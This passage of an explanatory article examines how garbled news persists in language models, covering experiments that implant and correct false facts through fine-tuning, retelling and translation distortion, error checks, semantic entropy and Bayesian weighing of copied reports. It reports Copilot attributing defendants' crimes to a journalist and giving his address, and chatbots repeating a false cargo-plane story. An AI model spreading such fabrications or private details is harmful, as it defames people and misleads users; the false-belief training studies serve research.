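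The direct questions also missed some damage. Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3–26.4 points, more than the extra choices of the false capital could explain. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest match may be a third city. In lighter training runs, some facts still passed the direct test but led to more wrong choices in the game.

For the correction test, the researchers further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on data in which every true statement about 11 capitals had been replaced with a false one. They then trained it on the true statements. They did this three times, each time with a different set of capitals. The corrected models preferred the right capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed an ordinary factual check. But their average accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card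 at random. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction training.

The false capitals did not determine those decisions. Only 25 of 825 boards ended with the false capital, and the misled models had scored 81.1–93.5% in the game before the correction. Their accuracy fell sharply during the correction, and afterwards they answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was the right answer. They also did badly on questions that placed the true and false capitals in the same group of four, where believing in Berlin instead of Paris makes no difference to the answer. They got 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the models without false training.

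The corrective training restored the model's preference for "The capital of France is Paris" but damaged its ability to use that fact in a yes-or-no question. The earlier false training must have contributed, because the same correction left the other models largely intact. Why the false training made models so easy to damage is unknown.

A milder version of the experiment added the false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them. This is closer to news, where accurate and garbled reports usually circulate together. Correction again restored the direct answers, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some trace of the error remained, since the corrected models used the false capital on 125 of 165 boards when told to, compared with 72 of 165 for models that had never learned it.

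These correction results come from three runs of each version of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu also tried Llama and Gemma models, but correction harmed those models' decisions even when they had received only truthful training, so those runs can't isolate the effect of a false history.

Arguing with a model does not reliably remove a learned falsehood either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 40,000 invented documents for each of 24 false claims. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense only slightly reduced their agreement with the claims. The models also still agreed with most of the claims after four rounds of objections from another AI model, although claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, held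 up less well.

Longer reasoning did not help much, and the false claims persisted at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. The results for events after the knowledge cutoff are harder to interpret. The researchers chose surprising real events and invented versions in which those events had not happened, so many of the false versions were already plausible to the original model.

### The continued influence effect in people

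Psychologists have long observed that a false claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after an explicit retraction. They call this the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes research in which even detailed corrections rarely removed all of the influence. Corrections worked better when they offered another explanation in place of the retracted claim.

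Tian and Rizoiu compare their gist errors with this effect and with fuzzy-trace theory, an account of human memory in which the meaning of a message outlasts exact details such as numbers. The resemblance is closest in the bushfire answers, which preserved the arrests but not the figure. But nobody had retracted the claim in that experiment, so it can't show continued influence after a correction. The capitals game did include a correction, but most of the later errors had nothing to do with the false capital, whereas people under continued influence still reason from a claim after hearing it retracted.

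People do not always keep believing an error after it is corrected. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI model persuaded participants to believe more strongly in a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Participants ended up believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation. That correction was much more thorough than a typical newspaper correction, and it told people why they had come to believe the claim.

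The research on people suggests that corrections in training data would work better if they explained the error as well as denying it. "Police did not arrest 183 arsonists" leaves a genuine police figure unexplained, and a better correction would also explain what the 183 counted. It is not known whether explanations help language models in the same way, and the poor results after accurate bushfire passages give reason for doubt.

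### Adding corrections and fact-checks

For official documents, adding the correction is mostly clerical. The EU's legal website already links laws to their corrections, the publisher of internet standards issues its own in a machine-readable format, and the scholarly registry Crossref lists retractions. Gracia proposes that each document in a dataset carry a link to its correction, so that developers can replace the text, flag it or leave it out. News corrections are more scattered, and fact-checks are the nearest equivalent.

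The most direct evidence on fact-checks comes from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, an audit of four leading models. Researchers collected 2,268 responses to 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations. Most of these fabrications would be invented reports in the terms used for the bushfires. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of those that none had. They repeated disinformation in only 3% of all responses, but another 16% left the reader unable to tell whether the claim was true.

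The 17-point gap doesn't prove that fact-checks caused the improvement, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which also attract ordinary reporting that contradicts them. In an exploratory analysis, the models echoed the vocabulary of fact-checks published before their training ended, which is consistent with having learned from them. A controlled test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the fact-checks and one without.

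NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* attributes a similar finding, possibly from the same study, to Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers. It also describes a working paper by Wack, in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. A fact-check may therefore help most with an obscure story, where it could be the only reliable account. But the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that some chatbots still gave wrong answers after it had published a fact-check.

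The audit's findings appear to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' work, in which documents that rejected a claim taught models to accept it. The results may differ because a good fact-check describes what happened as well as rejecting the false claim, and because other accurate reports usually accompany it in the training data. The audit examined only finished models, so it can't separate these influences.

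### Labelling sources and dates

One form of metadata conditioning is putting web addresses in front of training documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes removing the addresses in the last stage of training so that the finished model can work without them. Adding a suitable address to a user's prompt could then improve results further and reduce harmful output. The paper does not cover how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

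Labels can make models worse at interpreting short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden structure of every text. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring that structure from a short prompt, but with longer prompts they caught up and did better on the tasks that followed. If the same holds for ordinary language, these models would do worse on brief questions, which is how many people ask about the news.

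It is also uncertain how much a label changes what a model believes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models learned more from lines whose label had been reliable before. Slocum and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether they attributed their false documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Consistency among the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered far more. The two results may be compatible, because all of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the same false claim, and a label is more useful when documents disagree.

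None of this tests the labels that would help most with garbled news, those marking a document as out of date or corrected by a later one. Gracia's models used such labels almost perfectly, but the labels were in the prompt, next to both versions. In training, a model usually processes the original and the correction at different times, possibly millions of documents apart. Nobody has yet shown that dates and correction labels in pretraining (a model's main training) would lead the model to answer with the corrected version.

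### Training on the true statement

Tian and Rizoiu found that the simplest response to a false claim in training data, removing it and continuing to train, leaves the error in place. They took Qwen models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on geography statements that did not mention those countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

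Training on new text about other subjects did not help either. Afterward, a Llama model still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and a Gemma model in all 12. After training on the true statements, both models got all 12 right. The correction lasted through another 512,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of text that did not mention the affected facts.

Removing a false claim before training begins prevents the model from learning it. The experiments, however, used models that had already learned the error, and for those, training on the true statement clearly works better than leaving the subject out. The researchers tested this as additional training on existing models, repeating a few facts many times. It is unknown how many repetitions of a true statement would offset a false one during pretraining, when both are mixed into far more text.

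Correction and further training could also have serious side effects. After both, the Llama model gave no valid answer to any of 768 decision questions, and models that had never been trained on false information failed in the same way. To try to protect the Gemma model, Tian and Rizoiu mixed practice on unrelated decision tasks into its correction. It then both recalled the facts and made the right decisions in 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 of 24 when it had trained on the facts alone.

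## Recognising a garbled report

Because further training does not reliably remove a false story, a model often has to judge an account when it answers. It rarely has every earlier version to compare, so it has to use the version in its context or memory to infer what previous tellers changed. These changes follow patterns, many of which psychologists described long before language models existed.

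### Retelling by people

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the standard method, serial reproduction. One person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on down a chain. *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reissued chapter of Bartlett's 1932 book *Remembering*, presents the method as a way to study the combined effect of changes made by many individuals. His best-known chain started from "The War of the Ghosts", a story with mythological elements alien to his English participants. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one participant turned the ghosts into a tribe named "ghosts". The story got shorter and more conventional until it reached a stereotyped form, and then it changed very little.

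Allport and Postman (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, describe experiments on rumour from the 1940s. A volunteer heard a description, with about 20 details, of a picture they could not see. They repeated it to a second volunteer, who repeated it to a third, and so on. More than 40 groups took part, including students, soldiers, police officers and schoolchildren. In the 11 experiments they plotted, about 70% of the details were lost after five or six retellings, with the steepest loss at the start.

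Allport and Postman called this loss "levelling". They used "sharpening" for the extra emphasis on the details that remain, and "assimilation" for changes that bring a story closer to what the teller expects. Assimilation causes the most trouble for a news answer because it replaces a true detail with a false one. One picture in their experiments showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, and people usually reported that it carried medical supplies. Another showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the final report placed the razor in the Black man's hand.

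Mathematical models of such chains make the same prediction. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the surviving content drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected. A garbled account can therefore be more plausible than the accurate one, so a language model that judges a report by its plausibility will tend to approve the errors that retelling produces.

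Rumours don't always become distorted as they spread, so Allport and Postman went too far in concluding that a rumour is never a valid guide to belief. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour outside the laboratory and found no distortion. Familiar material changes less in retelling. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, the story of the vanishing hitchhiker survived five retellings better than "The War of the Ghosts" did. People also recalled stories more accurately for a strict audience than for a lenient one. So a long chain of retellings doesn't prove that a claim is false. A short, striking claim can be repeated many times unchanged, even if it was wrong from the start.

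### Retelling by language models

Breithaupt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same retelling task they had given to people, with 116 short stories and three retellings of each. People kept changing the stories, and 55–60% of the words and concepts in each retelling were new. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in its first retelling and changed little after that. In one story, a lonely man's neighbours used work as an excuse to avoid his talk about politics. ChatGPT's first retelling presented the excuse as fact, saying that they declined "due to work", and the next two retellings repeated the error. The study used an early model from the GPT-3 generation.

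A newer experiment found the same early loss. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay it 100 times, each time from the previous version alone. They repeated the chain 100 times. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 relays. The text shrank to about 50 words.

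The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also held up well. The vote count survived in 30% of chains and dates in 35%, while percentages, quotations and hedges mostly disappeared within one to three relays. The first details to vanish were the ones a reader would need to check the story. Some of the loss reflects the instruction, which told the model to share "the important parts". All of these figures come from one invented article.

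Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, written with different degrees of certainty. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 relays all ten were near 4.4. Tentative passages became more confident and emphatic ones less so. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how sure the original writer was from a moderately confident tone in a heavily processed text. Human readers rated relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

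Translation produces a different pattern, because a translator is supposed to keep everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 150 texts from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had small models translate them into another language and back 100 times. Another model checked how many claims in each version still matched the original. On the news texts, accuracy fell four to six times as fast through Thai as through French. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little Thai in training, although Thai also differs more from English in script and grammar than French does. Accuracy fell much faster on longer routes, and when two models shared a chain that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round, only about 5% of the claims matched after ten rounds.

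One example began as a BBC story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the story was nearly intact, though the car was damaged instead of written off. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it, and there had been an explosion.

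The experiment translated a story 100 times, which no newsroom does, and used models with seven to nine billion parameters. Distortion also depended on the randomness setting and the instructions. With almost all randomness switched off, a model translating through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter instruction to add, omit or change nothing preserved more of the original.

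Larger models still make such errors when they rework a document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second edit should undo the first, such as splitting a charity's accounts by type of expense and then merging them again. After one pair, the three best models scored 94–97 out of 100 for restoring the original. After ten pairs they scored 72–81, and the average across all 19 models was about 50. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the finished document marked them. These tasks were harder than most summaries of a news story, so the figures don't estimate error rates in journalism. But they show that damage from rewriting can keep accumulating, whereas a summary tends to lose most of its detail early and then settle.

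### Machine translation on the web

It is hard to establish how much of a model's training text has been through a translation program. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) matched sentences with the same meaning across 90 languages and found 6.4 billion sentences that exist in at least two. Of the distinct English sentences in the web pages it used, 9.4% had a counterpart in at least one other language, as did 17.5% of the French ones. Those percentages include originals and human translations as well as machine translations.

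Thompson and colleagues infer from poor translation quality that programs produced most of the translations of sentences that existed in eight or more languages. Those sentences scored an average of 68.3 on an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 74.5 for sentences that existed in only two languages, and people rarely pay for eight bad translations of the same sentence. Sentences translated into many languages make up far more of the text in less common languages. Among the ten languages with the least material, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 among the ten with the most.

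News accounted for only 12.2% of a sample of English sentences that existed in two languages and 9.5% of those in eight or more, where opinion and small talk dominated. When the researchers looked up some of the sentences in eight or more languages, most came from low-quality advice articles that someone had apparently written in English to earn advertising money. The pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made fluent translation almost free, and the share today could be very different.

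For garbled news, the number of languages matters more than the overall percentage. If one site mistranslates a police statement and other sites machine-translate its article, the same false sentence can appear in eight languages and look like eight separate national reports. The experiments on coherent errors suggest that training gives a model little protection against an error that is the same everywhere.

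### Lost negation

Dropping the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but usually leaves it grammatical. Retellers also tend to rephrase negative statements as positive ones. In Breithaupt and colleagues' retelling chains, negations made up 1.01% of the words in human versions and 0.47% in ChatGPT's.

Errors in official texts are often well documented because someone later published a correction. Gracia found one in an EU regulation on plastics that touch food. One language version originally made a safety test optional, and the correction made it mandatory. A similar error in an internet standard didn't involve the word "not". The standard allowed a "larger" initial burst of data when it should have said "smaller".

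A translation can also keep a negation and still get the meaning wrong. When the New South Wales police commander Gary Worboys told reporters that "all of those people aren't" arsonists, he could have meant that none of them were or that some were not. Police had charged 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires, so he must have meant that some were not. A translator who chose "none" would have had him deny that any of them were arsonists.

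A garbled sentence often looks normal, so the sign of an error is usually that it conflicts with its context. An official appears to confirm an accusation against their own organisation, or a person seems to welcome a decision that they criticise two paragraphs later. To check, a model can find the original sentence and ask opposite questions about it, for example whether the minister said that the army fired first and whether the minister denied it. If it answers yes to both, it has retained the topic of the statement but not the minister's position.

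### Swapped roles

In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot attributed a false criminal history to the German journalist Martin Bernklau, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. When asked who he was, Copilot described a 54-year-old man from the Tübingen area who had been accused of abusing children and had confessed in court. It also called him an escaped psychiatric patient and a man who cheated widows. These descriptions were of defendants in cases Bernklau had covered. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number and offered directions to his home.

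The error probably arose because a court reporter's name appears above hundreds of articles about crimes, often without a sentence explaining that the reporter only wrote them, so the name becomes strongly associated with the crimes. Heise online points out that the same could happen to lawyers, judges and others whose work involves defendants. It is unclear how much of the error came from Copilot's training and how much from the way it processed the pages it found by searching.

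Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person could count as the author of the statements. Copilot stopped making the accusations after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but it repeated them a few days later. Links to the newspaper articles would not have solved the problem, because the articles were accurate and Copilot had mixed up the people involved.

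Two signs in this case suggested that the report was garbled. Copilot attributed several unrelated crimes to one man, when it was far more likely that he had written about them. His name also appeared in the same place, above the text, in all the reports of those crimes. Roles can also be swapped to fit a stereotype, as with the razor, so a report shouldn't be trusted more just because everyone in it behaves as expected.

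A model can check a report by finding a sentence in a source in which the named person performs the act. The byline "By Martin Bernklau" doesn't meet this test, nor does a paragraph that merely mentions both him and a defendant. It also helps to write out the opposite version ("the defendant did it, Bernklau reported it") and check which version the source supports. The lorry story would fail this test by its fiftieth round, because nobody compensates a bus in any early version.

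### Changed numbers and units

Numbers are easy to copy and easy to separate from what they measure. In the lorry story, £50,000 was first the value of a car, then a fine, and then a compensation payment in dollars. Allport and Postman's American volunteers changed kilometres on a signpost to miles, and one prominent figure in a picture to "four" or "several". Sometimes the digits themselves are wrong. Gracia found an internet standard that gave the code for one type of message as 51 instead of 53.

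Unit errors are easy to spot because the digits stay the same. Converting £50,000 into dollars gives a different number, so if the same figure appears in two currencies, or in both miles and kilometres, somebody changed the unit without converting the amount. A subgroup exactly as large as the whole group is just as suspicious, as when 183 people facing legal action were reported as 183 arsonists.

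A report can garble a percentage by changing what it is a percentage of. Thompson and colleagues found that 57.1% of the sentences in their collection existed in three or more languages, but the collection contained only sentences with a translation. Leaving out that condition produces the claim that more than half of the web is translated, which they never made and which their figure for English contradicts.

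A model can check a number by writing down what was counted, the unit, the place and the period, then looking for each in the source. If any of the four is missing, the model can't compare the figure with another, even if the two are identical.

### Words with two legal meanings

The English edition of the heise online article introduces its own error when its summary says that Bernklau reported on "negotiations". The rest of the article makes clear that he covered trials. The German original presumably had *Verhandlungen*, which can mean either negotiations or court hearings. Heise online translated the text with technical assistance, and the error got past an editor's review, probably because "reported on negotiations" is natural English.

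Legal terms are easily garbled in translation because ordinary words have special meanings in court and the categories of one legal system often have no exact match in another. They can also be garbled within one language, as happened with "legal action" and "deliberate" in the New South Wales police figures.

The usual sign is a legal term that fits its sentence but not the story around it. For example, an article may mention "negotiations" when the rest of it is about defendants and confessions. Another sign is that translated reports place the same case at different stages, such as when a suspect is "accused" in one and "convicted" in another on the same day. A model can check by identifying the word in the original language, looking up its legal meanings, and working out which procedural step took place. A charge produces a charge sheet and a court date, and a conviction produces a judgment.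 If the report gives a court date next month, the word translated as "convicted" probably meant "charged".

### Merged events

Allport and Postman noticed that people save effort by combining separate items into one. For example, people described a row of different advertising cards in a subway carriage as "a billboard". News writers do the same with events that share a place, a name or a number. The PragerU video about the bushfires combined a police start date with a newspaper's five-state total.

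A merged story is difficult to catch by searching for its parts, because each part is genuine. A search for the November start date would turn up the police statement, and one for the five-state total would turn up the newspaper. However, no early source contains all the details of a merged story. A model can check for this by listing the story's date, place, people and figures, with the earliest document that contains each one. If those documents fall into two sets with nothing in common, the story probably describes two events.

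The same kind of list can reveal that a report has merged several people into one. Copilot described Bernklau as an abuser, an escaped patient and a swindler, and a list would have shown that each description came from a separate trial with its own defendant.

### Old news presented as new

People shift stories towards the present as they retell them. In Allport and Postman's example, a man bought a chicken on the black market last week for $1.50 a pound, and people usually retell this as "they are charging $1.50 a pound". The price is right, but the retelling presents a single past purchase as the current price. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the newspaper's arson toll of 183, which included some cases from before the fire season.

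Lost dates make the error more likely. Ghafouri and Ferrara's news story mentioned "Tuesday", "January", "September 2026" and "2019", and only about a third of such references survived the relays. Even a date that survives may not help, because when another site copies the article a year later, readers can't tell from the word "Tuesday" alone which Tuesday it means.

A report may be garbled if it uses the present tense without a full date, gives a weekday or month without a year, or describes an official by a post they no longer hold. The date on the page is a poor check because it often shows when someone copied or updated the text. A better check is to look for the earliest appearance of the report's most specific detail, such as an exact quotation or an unusual number. If a quotation was circulating two years before the event supposedly happened, either the event is old or someone has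 attached an old quotation to a new event.

### Asking the same question many times

Most of these checks need a document, which a model answering from memory doesn't have. But it can answer the same question several times. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the answers can differ. If they agree in meaning, the model's memory of the event is stable, and if they don't, the model is guessing or has stored several versions.

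Semantic entropy turns this scatter into a number. Someone samples a set of answers and groups them by meaning, so that two answers go together if each implies the other. "Police charged 24 people" and "two dozen people face charges" belong in one group despite their different wording. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. (Some versions weight the answers by the probability that the model assigned to them instead of counting them.)

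Suppose a model is asked ten times what New South Wales police had done about suspected arson by 6 January 2020. The answers are invented for this example.

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 4 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 3 |
| 133 people arrested for arson | 2 |
| 18 people arrested for arson | 1 |

The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28, which is high enough to show that the model shouldn't rely on its memory. The most common answer happens to be correct. But grouping the same ten answers only by what police did gives six for "arrested for arson" and four for "charged", with an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The most common version depends on how the answers are grouped, so each part of a claim should be tested separately.

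Grouping matters even more when the answers disagree on only one detail. If all ten answers claimed arson arrests but each gave a different number, the entropy would be 2.30 for the number and zero for the arrests. A model that left out the number and kept the claim of arrests would make a gist error, and readers would lose the strange figure that might have prompted them to check.

Repeating a question in identical words tests only the randomness in a model's choices. Rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on its phrasing, and changing the order of the material can show that an answer that looked like knowledge was a guess. When Gracia reversed the order of the original and corrected passages, the four larger models chose the same version both times in only 44 of 236 unlabelled pairs.

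Asking the same question in several languages reveals more, because the answers can draw on what the model learned from different bodies of text. Copilot rejected one false story in English but accepted it in Slovenian, an inconsistency that asking in only one language would have missed. If the chatbot searches the web, the inconsistency may come from the search results rather than from what the model learned, since retrieval works less well in some languages, such as Hindi.

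When a model gives different answers in different languages, the difference doesn't show which answer to believe, and the English one is not automatically safer. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports how often ten leading chatbots produced a false claim or no answer when the company NewsGuard tested them on news questions in seven languages. French had the lowest failure rate, at 34%, followed by Italian at 39%. English and German were both at about 43%, and Russian had the highest rate, at 55%. Because these rates combine false answers with missing ones, they don't show how many false claims would have been exposed by asking in a second language.

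### When every answer is wrong

Consistency sampling detects unstable memories, so it can miss an error that was consistent across the training text. If nearly every article had the same mistranslation, a model can give the false version ten times out of ten, and the entropy of its answers is then zero. More samples would not help, and neither would rewording the question if the model has learned the story well enough to recognise it in any form.

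Separate models can share an error too. In Gracia's test of 59 questions on corrected laws, all five models committed to the same version on nine questions, giving the corrected version on six and the erroneous one on three. One of the three concerned the safety test for plastics, which every model wrongly said was optional. Nine questions are too few for a reliable error rate, and the test used passages known to contain mistakes, which makes shared errors more likely than in ordinary use. Still, five models from three developers are more varied than five answers from one model, and on those three questions their agreement did not show that the answer was correct.

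Agreement across languages has a similar weakness. If programs translated one false article into eight languages, a model may have learned the same error in all of them, so matching answers in Slovenian, French and Thai could all come from that one article. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that a memory needs checking. When the answers agree, the model still has to find out where the story came from.

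## Weighing accounts that disagree

Tracing a story to its origin helps only if the model then weighs each account correctly. Under probability theory, a hundred copies of one report count as little more evidence than the report itself.

### The odds rule

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4. A report's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the accounts are independent,

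posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of account 1 × likelihood ratio of account 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the reports. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Dividing the final odds by the final odds plus 1 converts them to a probability.

If a newspaper would run a certain kind of story with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, its report has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The ratio depends on both probabilities, although people might loosely describe the paper as right 80% of the time. A website that publishes every rumour it receives has a ratio of 1, because it is as likely to publish a false rumour as a true one.

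Two accounts are independent, in the sense used here, if, once we know whether the claim is true, one account doesn't make the other more likely. Two reporters who each telephone an airport are nearly independent, but a reporter and an editor elsewhere who rewrites her article are not.

### Cargo planes and Iran

On 14 June 2025, the day after Israel and Iran began attacking each other with missiles, anonymous accounts on X posted that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and flown secretly to Iran. Their evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 with a plane icon over Iran (Lin, 2025, *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*). The screenshot showed a flight by Cargolux, a Luxembourg freight airline. Cargolux issued a denial the next day, according to Chronicle.lu (2025).

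The British newspaper The Telegraph reported on the supposed flights on 17 June, two days after the denial. The Australian site News.com.au repeated the story, citing The Telegraph. Fox News (2025) also drew on The Telegraph, but further down it quoted Tuvia Gering, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, who correctly explained that these were regular cargo flights from China to Europe. They stopped in Ashgabat, the capital of Turkmenistan, a few dozen kilometres from the Iranian border. Flightradar24 lost the planes' signals as they came in to land there, so its map showed an estimated route, as the site's posts explained in Air Cargo News (2025). People who shared the screenshot mistook this estimate for the planes' recorded path.

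On 20 June NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran, and six repeated the claim as fact. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that it was the most widely repeated false claim in that month's audit. Perplexity's automated X account had told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed a landing in Iran. Newer chatbots do better with false stories in general. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six of them 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, and they debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time.

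### What a copy adds

The odds rule shows what those "multiple credible reports" should have counted for. All the figures in this calculation are assumptions chosen for illustration.

If the prior odds are even, one newspaper report with a likelihood ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of the claim. Cargolux then denies it. If a first-hand source like this is right 95% of the time, the denial has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 against the claim. The odds fall to 4 ÷ 19, or 0.21, so the claim has a 17% chance of being true.

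Nine more outlets now publish the story. Each copies the first report with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes its own inquiries, which are right 80% of the time. An outlet therefore publishes the story with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it is false. The ratio for each outlet is 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.07, and the combined ratio for all nine is about 1.77.

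| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One newspaper report | 4 | 80% |
| The report and Cargolux's denial | 0.21 | 17% |
| The same, plus nine reports that are probably copies | 0.37 | 27% |
| The same, with the nine counted as independent | about 55,000 | 99.998% |

One more independent report would have multiplied the odds by 4, more than all nine probable copies do together, and raised the probability from 17% to 46%.

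The real coverage showed many signs of copying. The Standard's *Mysterious disappearance of Chinese cargo flights near Iran raises questions* credited the flight data to The Telegraph and Fox News as though they were two sources, but Fox News had taken its description of the route from The Telegraph. Business Today's *Red cargo mystery* (2025) and The Washington Stand's *China Sends 3 Mysterious Cargo Planes toward Iran* (2025) both said that planes of this type carry military equipment under government contracts. Business Today, The Standard and Fox News all found it suspicious that nobody had seen the planes in European airspace, and the chatbot DeepSeek made the same point in its answer to NewsGuard.

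Copying can also make a story look better sourced than it is. NewsGuard rates The Telegraph at 75 out of 100 for reliability and News.com.au at 100. The News.com.au article relied on The Telegraph's story, which repeated a claim from anonymous posts. A model that weighted the story by the highest-rated outlet carrying it would have used News.com.au's score.

The discount applies to denials too. Chronicle.lu and Air Cargo News carried the same Cargolux statement, so together they are one denial.

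### An interested denial and checkable data

Cargolux had reasons to deny the flights whether or not they took place. Iranian airspace was off limits to commercial aircraft, a secret arms delivery would have been a scandal, and a Chinese state airline owns a minority stake in the company. The 95% assumed earlier is therefore generous.

An airline with an interest in denying a claim will still deny it if it is false, but is also more likely to deny it if it is true, so the denial is weaker evidence. Suppose Cargolux would issue a denial 95% of the time if the story was false and 50% of the time if it was true. The likelihood ratio against the claim falls from 19 to 1.9, and the probability of the claim after all ten reports rises from 27% to 79%. If Cargolux was certain to deny the story either way, the ratio would be 1 and the probability 88%.

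So the answer depends heavily on how much one trusts an airline's press office, which a language model has little way to judge. Flight records help because they don't depend on Cargolux's honesty. NewsGuard searched Flightradar24's history for the flight numbers shown in the screenshots and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Gering pointed out that planes with the same tail numbers reappeared a few hours later, taking off from Turkmenistan. Flightradar24's communications director, Ian Petchenik, confirmed that the line over Iran was a temporary estimate.

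Suppose that records like these would turn up 98% of the time if the planes had gone no further than Ashgabat, and 2% of the time if they had gone on to Iran. The second figure is above zero because a plane could cross the border and return while nobody was receiving its signal. The records are then 49 times as likely if the planes stopped in Ashgabat, which is evidence against the claim that they went on to Iran.

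| How the model treats Cargolux's denial | Probability before the flight records | Probability after the flight records |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence (ratio of 19) | 27% | 0.8% |
| Weak evidence (ratio of 1.9) | 79% | 7% |
| No evidence (ratio of 1) | 88% | 13% |

The claim ends up improbable in every row, so a model with the flight records can reach the right conclusion without deciding how much to trust Cargolux. The records can also mislead, since the rumour began when somebody misread a map on the same website. A screenshot of an estimated route is different evidence from a history of landings and take-offs, even though the same company publishes both.

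The prior also matters. With a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the 79% in the middle row would have been 29%. Lin notes that the story seemed plausible because China and Iran are partners, but Gering thought a major European freight company was an unlikely channel for secret Chinese weapons. A fair prior has to reflect both considerations. It should not include the impression that "everyone is reporting this", because the likelihood ratios already count the reports.

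### Reliability estimated from agreement

A model isn't given figures like 80% and 0.9. Researchers in a field called truth discovery try to estimate them by comparing what many sources have published about many subjects.

TruthFinder, an early algorithm, rates each claim by the reliability of the sources that make it, then rates each source by the claims it has made, and repeats both steps until the ratings settle. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, criticize the first step for treating a claim's probability as the chance that at least one of its sources is right, and for ignoring sources that give a different answer. If ten outlets that are each right 80% of the time made the same claim, its probability would be 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or about 99.99999%, regardless of what Cargolux said. TruthFinder reduces such figures to allow for copying, but by the same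 factor whether or not any source copied.

### Copies betrayed by shared errors

Dong and colleagues estimate copying separately for each pair of sources. They reason that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but two independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

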